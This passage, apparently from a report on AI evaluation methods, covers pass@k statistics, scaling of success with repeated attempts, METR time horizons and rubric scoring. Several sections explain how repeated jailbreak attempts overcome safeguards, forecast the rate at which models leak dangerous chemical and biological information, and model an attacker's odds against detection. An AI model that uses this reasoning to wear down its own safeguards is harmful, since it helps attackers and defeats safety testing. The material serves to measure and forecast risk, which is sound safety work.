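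An estimator can be right on average and still be imprecise. One success in 200 runs would have given an estimate of 50%, and three would have given 88%.

The formula also requires independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against applying it to the test cases of a single program, which are not separate attempts. Real attackers' attempts aren't independent either, since attackers can read an error message and change their approach, so their chance of success may be higher than pass@k suggests.

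### After a run of failures

When no run succeeds, the estimator gives 0 for every $k$ up to $n$, which can be badly misleading. A hundred failures leave a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, and at 3%, fifty tries would succeed at least once 78% of the time. In general, $n$ failures and no successes leave an upper bound on pass@k of

$$1 - 0.05^{k/n}.$$

For $k = n$ this is 95%. So after a hundred failures, we still can't rule out, at the usual confidence level, that the model has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next hundred attempts.

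To bring the bound on pass@k below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 failed runs for each attempt she assumes an attacker can make. For 50 attempts, that is nearly 3,000 runs, which is feasible for short programming problems but rarely for agent tasks that take hours. Splitting such a task into milestones also causes problems if the model fails several of them every time.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

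Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, use a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until $r$ of them are correct. If that takes $K$ samples, the score is $r/K$. Easy questions need few samples, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones. They capped $K$ at 100,000 and could measure success rates of around one in 100,000.

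To save computation, they set $r$ to only 1 or 2, which makes the score too high on average. If the true rate is one in a thousand and $r$ is 1, the average score is about 0.7%, seven times the true rate, because an early lucky success gives a very high score. Using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ as the score, with $r$ of at least 2, would remove this bias.

Hu and colleagues used the scores of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict those of a model with 2.4 billion. The best of their four predictions was for HumanEval, where they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. On a second series of models, the HumanEval prediction was about 3% too high in relative terms, and the prediction for a task of guessing films from emojis was 19% too high. Even a 19% error is small enough to be useful for tasks on which small models would score zero in ordinary tests.

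The finer measurement did not make every task predictable. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success rates rose smoothly but accelerated beyond the scaling law that Hu and colleagues used for their forecasts. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries.

PassUntil works only where blind guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, random guessing would usually produce a "pass" within a few samples. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles were common words.

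### How success grows with more attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that used two stronger models.

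More attempts don't always help. None of the eight Pythia models solved any programming problems in 10,000 tries, perhaps because they were trained on less code.

Coverage often rises by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. That is odd, because on any one task the chance that every attempt fails, $(1-p)^k$, shrinks exponentially, so success should come fairly abruptly. An invented test with three equal groups of tasks explains the difference:

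| Attempts | Tasks with $p$ = 10% | Tasks with $p$ = 0.1% | Tasks with $p$ = 0.001% | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.01% | 22% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |

Each group of tasks goes from rare success to near-certain success within a few tenfold increases in the number of attempts. The groups need different numbers of attempts to get there, so the average success rate rises steadily. The easy tasks contribute nothing more to the rise beyond 100 attempts.

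Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this produces a power law,

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a k^{-b}.$$

For large $k$, the power law appears if the density of tasks with success rate $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. A few very hard tasks therefore determine the shape of the curve at large $k$. This was tested on mathematics problems and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. For Llama 3 8B, every harmful prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts. The model had no group of very resistant prompts, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

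Evaluators want to predict this curve without taking 10,000 samples per task. The standard estimator doesn't work for $k$ above $n$, and extending a fitted line can predict success rates above 100%. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates across all tasks. They also took more samples on the tasks with the fewest successes. Their predictions were closer to the results from 10,000 attempts per task than those of the older methods.

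The fit gives every task some chance of success, however small, so it will predict that enough attempts would eventually solve a dangerous task even if that task is beyond the model. Kazdan and colleagues also could not check success rates below one in 10,000, whereas the companies that run these models face far more attempts.

### Forecasting rare failures of safeguards

A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mainly from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the earlier requests to predict how the model would respond to the worst of the later ones. For each request they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks harmless in a single test, but its elicitation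 probability is 0.1%.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log Q(n) \approx A n^{-\beta}.$$

Jones and colleagues estimated this curve from the ten highest probabilities in their test set and extended it. Suppose the top request in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top request in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the top request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the top request in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

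They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a company to release a model with weak safeguards.

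A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and looked for a key term, and the forecasts remained accurate. The method depends on later requests resembling the test requests, but attackers change theirs when they fail. The forecasts extended to at most three orders of magnitude more requests than the test set contained.

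This method measures how often a model outputs information it should withhold. The model may have been able to produce it all along, so a higher elicitation probability can mean weaker safeguards with no gain in ability.

### Guesses, and successes that nobody recognises

Pass@k gives full credit for lucky guesses. In the weather-station task, a program that picked dates at random would name the hottest day at least once in 94% of sets of 1,000 guesses. A test with a large $k$ therefore needs to either require answers that are hard to guess, such as working programs, or check the reasoning as well as the answer.

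An attacker also has to know which attempt worked. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of competition mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they selected one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. These methods couldn't pick out correct answers that were rare among the attempts.

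Software solutions are easier to check because a program can be run to see whether it works, but the tests can still be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. The more attempts a model makes, the more chances it has to pass such a test by luck.

In some harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer, an attacker quickly learns whether an attempt worked. But laboratory work may take weeks, and a failure may not reveal which instruction was wrong. Someone who can't tell good instructions from bad gains little from a hundred versions, so for them the success rate of a single attempt is more informative than pass@100.

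### Coverage and reliability

Agents that do customer service and similar work need to succeed reliably, not just once in many tries. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that deal with customers, introduced pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. For a single task with success rate $p$, this is $p^k$, and the estimate from $c$ successes in $n$ attempts is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. A model with a 90% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten.

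The two measures can rank models differently. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 had the best coverage, with at least one success on 93.89% of tasks, but its score for succeeding all 20 times was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 47% on the second measure.

Coverage is the better guide to danger when attempts take few resources, failures don't harm the attacker and success is easy to recognise, as when an attacker searches for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer. Reliability matters more when materials are scarce, when one failure would alert the victim, or when an AI system has to work unaided for a long time.

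Many attacks lie in between. Suppose each failure leads to discovery with probability $d$, and the attacker keeps trying until he succeeds or the victim discovers him. His chance of success is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

With a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker succeeds 91% of the time if $d$ is 0.1%, but only 9% of the time if $d$ is 10%. The same model can be a serious or minor threat depending on $d$, so an evaluator should choose $k$ to match the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make.

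A safeguard has to work on every attempt, because an attacker who can repeat a request $k$ times needs only one success. The attacker's pass@k equals 1 minus the probability that the safeguard works all $k$ times.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. In 2025 researchers used pass@k to test whether this training teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often.

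In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models more efficient at finding solutions the base models could already reach, and can narrow the range of problems they solve.

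To check whether the base model was just guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, thought that pass@k gave base models too much credit. They counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and found that the trained model outperformed the base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the reasoning. They confirmed its reliability by hand, but even rare errors can have a large effect when $k$ is large. If a judge wrongly accepts one flawed attempt in a thousand, a model whose attempts are all flawed would still pass 64% of the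 time at $k$ = 1,024.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the base models had really overtaken the trained ones. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on answer length, only one met the paper's statistical standard, and narrowly. None met it after correction for the number of comparisons. The result could also depend on the length limit. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, the base model never overtook the trained version at that limit but clearly did at 32,000 tokens.

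With the longer limit and 1,060 new problems, Yang found real reversals for two models with 1.5 billion parameters but no clear evidence of a loss for two with 7 billion. The smaller models had improved on most hard problems. The reversals occurred because, on 2–3% of the problems the base model could solve, training had made the smaller models repeatedly give the same wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second.

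*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of how such a trade could arise. If training only moves probability between fixed strategies, and each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in the average single-attempt success rate must lower the success rate on some problem. But the result assumes that no new strategy can appear, so it can't show whether real training produces one.

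Some experiments suggest that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. A model with a success rate of up to about 1.2% could plausibly fail 256 times in a row, so it may already have been able to solve some of these problems, but only rarely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts, but it added guidance from a teacher, which could have supplied the new methods.

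Whether training creates an ability or makes an existing one more reliable matters less for safety than for theories of learning. If training raises the success rate on a dangerous task from 0.1% to 50%, an attacker with five attempts goes from a 0.5% chance of success to 97% either way. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a base model's pass@k neither predicts nor limits performance after further training, so developers cannot treat it as a ceiling. Evaluators should test both the base and trained models if an attacker could obtain both and make thousands of attempts, because the base model may solve a few tasks that the trained one no longer can.

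## Continuous measures when token probabilities are missing

To score the likelihood of a correct answer, an evaluator needs the model's token probabilities and has to know which text to score. With the strongest models and the longest tasks, she often lacks one or both, and has to infer progress from the model's output.

### Why the probability may be unusable

A company may sell access to a model through a service that returns only text. The model still computes token probabilities, but only the company's staff and evaluators with special access can read them.

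Reasoning models cause a problem that better access doesn't solve. Such a model writes a reasoning text $z$ before its answer $y$, and many different reasoning texts can lead to the same answer. Its chance of giving the correct answer to a question $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z),$$

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model could write. Nobody can compute this sum. With 50,000 possible tokens at each position, there are about $10^{47}$ texts that are only ten tokens long.

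An evaluator can estimate the probability that a model answers correctly after reasoning by letting it reason several times, reading the probability of the correct answer at the end of each attempt's reasoning, and averaging. Suppose four attempts give 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. The average is 0.50, which is also the share of attempts that end in the right answer. A model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the probabilities add little to a count of successes.

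She could instead score the answer directly after the question, but that measures how well the model answers without reasoning first. A model that nearly always multiplies two long numbers correctly when it writes out its working may give the product almost no probability as an immediate reply. If further training improved its reasoning but didn't change its immediate replies, the direct score would stay flat while the danger grew. Scoring the answer after a single reasoning text doesn't help much either, because one unlucky text can bring the probability close to zero.

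Some tasks have too many correct outputs for the probability of any one of them to be a good measure. Two correct answers such as "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" already split the model's probability between them, and the problem is far worse when thousands of different programs can sort a list. The probability of any one program is only a lower bound on the model's chance of success.

An agent's success also depends on things the model doesn't write, such as error messages and the contents of files. The probability of a run with actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$ is

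$$\prod_t p_{\text{model}}(a_t \mid \text{history})\; p_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid \text{history}, a_t),$$

and the token probabilities supply only the first factor. For the second, the evaluator has to run the agent in its environment.

The success rate over repeated samples avoids all these problems because it counts successes by any route. To use it, she must be able to repeat the task under the same conditions and recognise a success, and successes must be common enough to appear in the samples.

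### The likelihood of somebody else's reasoning

An evaluator who has a worked solution can measure how well a model predicts it, as Patel and colleagues did. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) used this method to choose training data for large models by testing small ones. Accuracy didn't work for this purpose because on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy and trended the wrong way, while larger models improved steadily.

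They gave the small model a frontier model's reasoning and scored each token $x_i$ by

$$-w_i \log p(x_i \mid x, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The weight $w_i$ comes from the frontier model's confidence in that token, rescaled from 0 to 1. The weighting is meant to reduce the influence of line breaks, numbering and phrasing, which have little to do with solving the problem.

The choice of reference text mattered a lot. Small models predict text well only if it resembles their training data. Across five benchmarks, their average loss was 74.7% lower on the frontier model's reasoning than on the benchmarks' own answers. Stock phrases such as "Final Answer:" made the measure worse.

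Ranking training datasets by very small models' results on this score gave the right order for a 1.2-billion-parameter model in 80.8% of pairs. The other methods needed at least 100 times as much compute to do as well. Koh and colleagues also related the one-billion-parameter model's score to the results of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models on six benchmarks, with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. They tested this by leaving out a fifth of the results at a time, so the large model's other scores had to be known already. In a test closer to a real forecast, they fitted the relationship on one training dataset and applied it to another, where it predicted a 7-billion-parameter model's results with little error.

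The method assumes that good reasoning resembles the reference. It also assumes that the frontier model is most confident where the reasoning matters most, which is doubtful. A strong model may be uncertain at the decisive step in a proof, and the weighting would then discount that step. By contrast, Patel and colleagues most often got their best single measure from rare tokens.

Nor does the method help with a closed commercial model, because it still needs probabilities for a text that the evaluator supplies.

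### The amount of help needed

Evaluators who can read only a model's output could count how many hints it needs to solve a task. For the weather-station task, they would write a fixed list of hints, such as which files belong to the station and which sensor is faulty, and reveal them one at a time until the model finds the date. A model that needs two hints is probably closer to succeeding alone than one that needs seven. This method works for any kind of output and can detect progress before the model succeeds without hints.

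A hint-based measure assumes that extra help never hurts and that each hint helps every model about equally. Neither assumption is certain. A hint can distract a model from an approach that would have worked, and if it gives away most of the solution, the test measures little more than whether the model can follow instructions.

### Ability inferred from passes and failures

Evaluators can also combine pass-fail results from many tasks into one continuous score. Item response theory, which comes from school and psychological testing, treats each result as evidence about a hidden, or latent, ability. In its simplest version, a model with ability $\theta$ passes a task of difficulty $z$ with probability

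$$p = \sigma(\theta - z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - z)}}.$$

If a model's ability $\theta$ equals a task's difficulty $z$, the model has a 50% chance of success. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by $e$, about 2.7. A second version, $\sigma(d(\theta - z))$, adds a discrimination $d$ for each task, which sets how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones.

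Suppose a model attempts five tasks with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a dangerous task has difficulty 4. In the simple version, the best estimate of $\theta$ is the value at which the expected number of passes, $\sum_j \sigma(\theta - z_j)$, equals the actual number.

| Tasks passed out of five | Estimated ability | Predicted chance on the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite estimate | None |
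| 1 | −1.93 | 0.3% |
| 2 | −0.59 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 1.93 | 11% |
| 5 | No finite estimate | None |

If one version of a model passes two tasks and the next passes three, the predicted chance of passing the dangerous task triples, though both versions would probably fail it. But five results are far too few for a good estimate. For the version that passes three, a 95% interval for that chance runs from about 0.4% to 22%.

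Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks uses the same kind of statistical model. Truong and colleagues use this kind of model to predict how scores grow with training compute. They first estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of existing AI models. A new AI model then answers a few questions, each chosen to be as informative as possible given its previous answers. In their data, ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a forecaster can extend the line and convert the predicted ability into a score on any question of known difficulty.

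They tested this on 6,612 saved versions of small models, using 500 of the 37,682 questions in ten benchmarks, 50 from each. The aim, as in *DataDecide*, was to find the best training data for a billion-parameter model. Their method beat the best conventional forecast on four benchmarks and about matched it on three. It failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the questions were too similar in difficulty to separate the models.

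The version Truong and colleagues prefer uses probabilities or success rates instead of passes and failures. In a simulation, results from two models were enough to recover the questions' difficulties, while with pass-fail results it took at least 64 models. But the simulated probabilities had a typical error of only 0.01. Measuring a success rate of one half that precisely takes about 2,500 runs. Truong and colleagues did that many for some questions, but it is far too many for a task that takes an agent hours.

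The approaches above treat ability as a single number that grows in the same way for every developer. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives each model family its own latent features, so families can improve at different rates as they grow.

### METR's time horizon

A bare ability score of 0.59 means nothing to most people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, replaced it with a length of time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the horizon, the fitted curve has the form

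$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where $b$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with $\ln h$ as the ability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty, except that people's working times set the difficulty.

If $b = 1$, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 20% of eight-hour tasks and 6% of 32-hour tasks. If its successor has an eight-hour horizon, the success rate on 32-hour tasks rises to 20%.

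METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred automatically gradable tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents attempt each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. For most tasks, METR paid skilled people to do the same work and averaged the times of those who succeeded.

An agent usually works for much less time than its horizon, and its chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker whose task is one the model always completes needs only one attempt.

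Time-horizon estimates become imprecise when a model passes nearly everything. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The same problem arose in tests of GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the 7.2-hour estimate in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* has a lower bound of 13 minutes and no upper bound.

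The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. People who give up would have needed longer, so averaging only the successful attempts underestimates how long hard tasks take. However, METR thinks its times are probably too long for professionals who already know a project, because the people it timed had little background on each task.

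The best horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. This is what the formula would suggest, since multiplying all the human times by the same factor scales every model's horizon equally and doesn't affect the trend. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower. The public data can't rule this out. However, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks in January, and the new horizons mostly fell within the old intervals.

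### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest results on abilities that could speed up AI research. They added some tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, so a working week is at the top of her range. Extending the long-run trend would have given less than 20 hours, so a forecaster who relied on it would have expected much weaker models.

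Results differed on tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The graded ratings therefore showed a year of progress that would not have appeared in a count of useful designs. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

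Progress is getting harder to measure partly because the tasks have become longer. METR had timed people on most of its original tasks, but Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. If those estimates are wrong by a factor of two, the horizons could be too. There are also only a few judgment tasks, so they can't yet support a trend. Matt Putz of METR called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

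It is also unclear how well success on tasks that a computer can mark carries over to ordinary work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Faisal also describes a comparison by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At 80% reliability, Naam put the time horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, while extrapolating METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as high. Part of the gap may come from human judging, since METR found earlier that agents score much lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it.

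### Tasks that the scale cannot place

A latent ability score estimated from passes can track progress only while models pass some tasks and fail others. In the five-task example, a model that passes nothing has no finite ability estimate, so the score can't distinguish it from a successor that also passes nothing. An evaluator who wants early warning that models are approaching a hard skill therefore needs easier tasks on the same scale, spaced closely enough that each new model passes a few more.

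She also has to know how hard the dangerous task is. Truong and colleagues estimate difficulty from earlier models' answers, so they can't estimate it for a question that every model fails. In their sampling experiments, they removed questions with extremely low success rates because these didn't help distinguish the models. She could instead measure difficulty by how long people take to do the task, even if no model has passed it. But if nobody has done the task either, she can only guess its difficulty.

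Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. Going from one hour to two and going from 20 hours to 40 are both one doubling, but the data don't show that they are equal gains in ability. A score without such a unit can still rank models, but it is a weaker basis for claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

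Finally, the easier tasks have to draw on the same skill as the dangerous one. Truong and colleagues predicted the ARC Challenge curve well from abilities measured on ARC Easy, but both are sets of school science questions. METR found similar exponential trends across fields but very different horizons, which it expects to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a model's week-long horizon in software how long a laboratory task it could guide someone through. If none of the tasks involves growing cells, a model could become much better at explaining how to grow them without any change in its score.

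## Checkpoint and rubric scores for multi-step tasks

A time horizon summarises a model's results on many tasks. Evaluators can also give credit for the parts of a single failed attempt that the agent got right. Some define intermediate results in advance, called checkpoints, and give credit for each one the agent reaches. Others use a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading the finished work.

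### A share of the work and a chance of finishing

The average share of a task's steps that an agent completes can be very different from its chance of finishing the task. Three agents could each average 60% on a ten-step task but succeed at different rates. The first completes every step in six runs out of ten and none in the other four, so it succeeds 60% of the time. The second has an independent 60% chance at each step and completes all ten in only 0.6% of its runs. The third, like Model C in the weather-station task, always completes the same six steps and never succeeds. An agent's success rate can't exceed its average score, because every successful run adds a full score to the average. Estimating the actual rate takes more measurements and some assumptions about how the steps depend on each other.

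Partial-credit scores can be much higher than completion rates. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 54.8% partial credit but completed 20.6% of the tasks.

### Scoring the same run in different ways

Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, introduce KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the web and turns the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has several checkpoints, such as a finished title slide, and each checkpoint has several steps, such as adding the presenter's name. If a task has $C$ checkpoints, and the agent completes $k_j$ of the $S_j$ steps in checkpoint $j$, the three partial scores are

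$$\text{share of steps} = \frac{\sum_j k_j}{\sum_j S_j}, \qquad \text{average checkpoint share} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \frac{k_j}{S_j},$$

$$\text{share of completed checkpoints} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[k_j = S_j].$$

The last is the strictest, since a checkpoint with one missing step earns nothing.

Steps can also carry weights. Li and colleagues score each job in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench as

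$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the score on part $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights are equal by default, with more on the final goal where needed. An evaluator could instead set each weight to the time a person needs for that part.

An invented task shows how much the choice matters. Two agents have to prepare the printed programme for a village concert, which has four checkpoints:

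- collect five details (the date, hall, ticket price, pieces and performers), at two minutes each for a person;
- write notes on the music and biographies of the performers, at 20 minutes each;
- fit the text onto two pages and place the photographs, at 15 minutes each;
- produce a file that the printing firm can use, which takes 20 minutes.

Neither Agent X nor Agent Y produces a usable file. Agent X collects all five details, writes the notes but not the biographies, and fits the text but misplaces the photographs. Agent Y gets only two details right because it copies the date, hall and price from last year's programme, but it writes both the notes and the biographies and completes the whole layout.

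| Scoring rule | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail score | 0 | 0 |
| Share of steps | 70% | 60% |
| Average checkpoint share | 50% | 60% |
| Share of completed checkpoints | 25% | 50% |
| Steps weighted by human time | 45% | 74% |
| Share of steps, capped at 40% if the date is wrong | 70% | 40% |
| Zero if the date is wrong, otherwise the average of the other steps | 67% | 0% |

X scores higher when every step counts equally, because half the steps are small details. Y scores higher when the longer steps get more weight, and X scores higher again when the date is treated as critical. The best scoring rule depends on how the work will be used. If Y's programme goes straight to the audience, people will come to the concert on the wrong day. If an organiser checks it first, she can correct the three details in a few minutes, and Y will have saved her more work than X.

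The best agent in KNOWS was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. It fully succeeded on 2.7% of tasks but completed 35.4% of checkpoints and 64.7% of steps, with an average checkpoint share of 70.0%. The other six set-ups never fully succeeded, though they completed between 13.6% and 46.7% of steps. Partial credit could also overstate the quality of an agent's work. Gill and colleagues considered one of Comet's slide decks unusable, but it earned credit for 59% of its steps. The share of checkpoints it completed, 14%, reflected its quality better.

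### Weights and critical items

Equal weights are simple, but *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that they let several minor criteria, such as tone and formatting, outweigh an essential one. They also give credit for the same quality more than once when criteria overlap. Finance experts therefore set the weights for *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets. When all 129 criteria apply, the correct file extension counts for 0.08% of the score and the accuracy of the final calculation counts for 10.36%.

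Exams for people can also give some steps more weight than others. In a veterinary skills exam described in *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills*, each item is worth one to three points depending on its importance, plus one if it is difficult. In suturing, holding the instruments correctly earns one point and keeping everything sterile earns three.

Even a large weight lets an agent make up for a fatal mistake elsewhere. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, prevent this in their test of agents that work across several websites. They arrange each rubric as a tree and mark some items as critical. For an item with critical parts $K$ and non-critical parts $N$, the score is

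$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any part in } K \text{ scores below } 1,\\ \text{the average over } N & \text{if all of } K \text{ pass and } N \text{ is not empty,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rule comes from *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of web research. Where there are non-critical parts, the critical ones add no credit, but they must pass for the others to count. *Mind2Web 2* also has sequential items, where an early failure cancels the later ones. If an agent has to find a paper and then its first author's email address, an address from the wrong paper is useless.

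Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-Eval*, a test of editing PowerPoint slides, object that this rule often gives zero to an attempt that made real progress. They average the critical items instead and subtract a penalty for failures on the others:

$$s = \max\{0,\; \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - 0.3\,(1 - \bar{s}_{\text{non}})\}.$$

Suppose the concert programme has two critical items, the date and the printable file. The *CAP* rule gives both agents zero. The *PPT-Eval* rule gives X 43% for getting one critical item and six of the eight others, but still gives Y zero.

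Zeroing the score for a missed critical item brings back the main drawback of using pass-fail scoring for early warning. Evaluators could instead report the critical items separately. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a similar approach in a training course for health workers in Nigeria. Trainees needed every critical step and at least 80% of the others to pass, but the examiners also calculated each trainee's percentage over all 62 items.

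### Rankings that reverse in real tests

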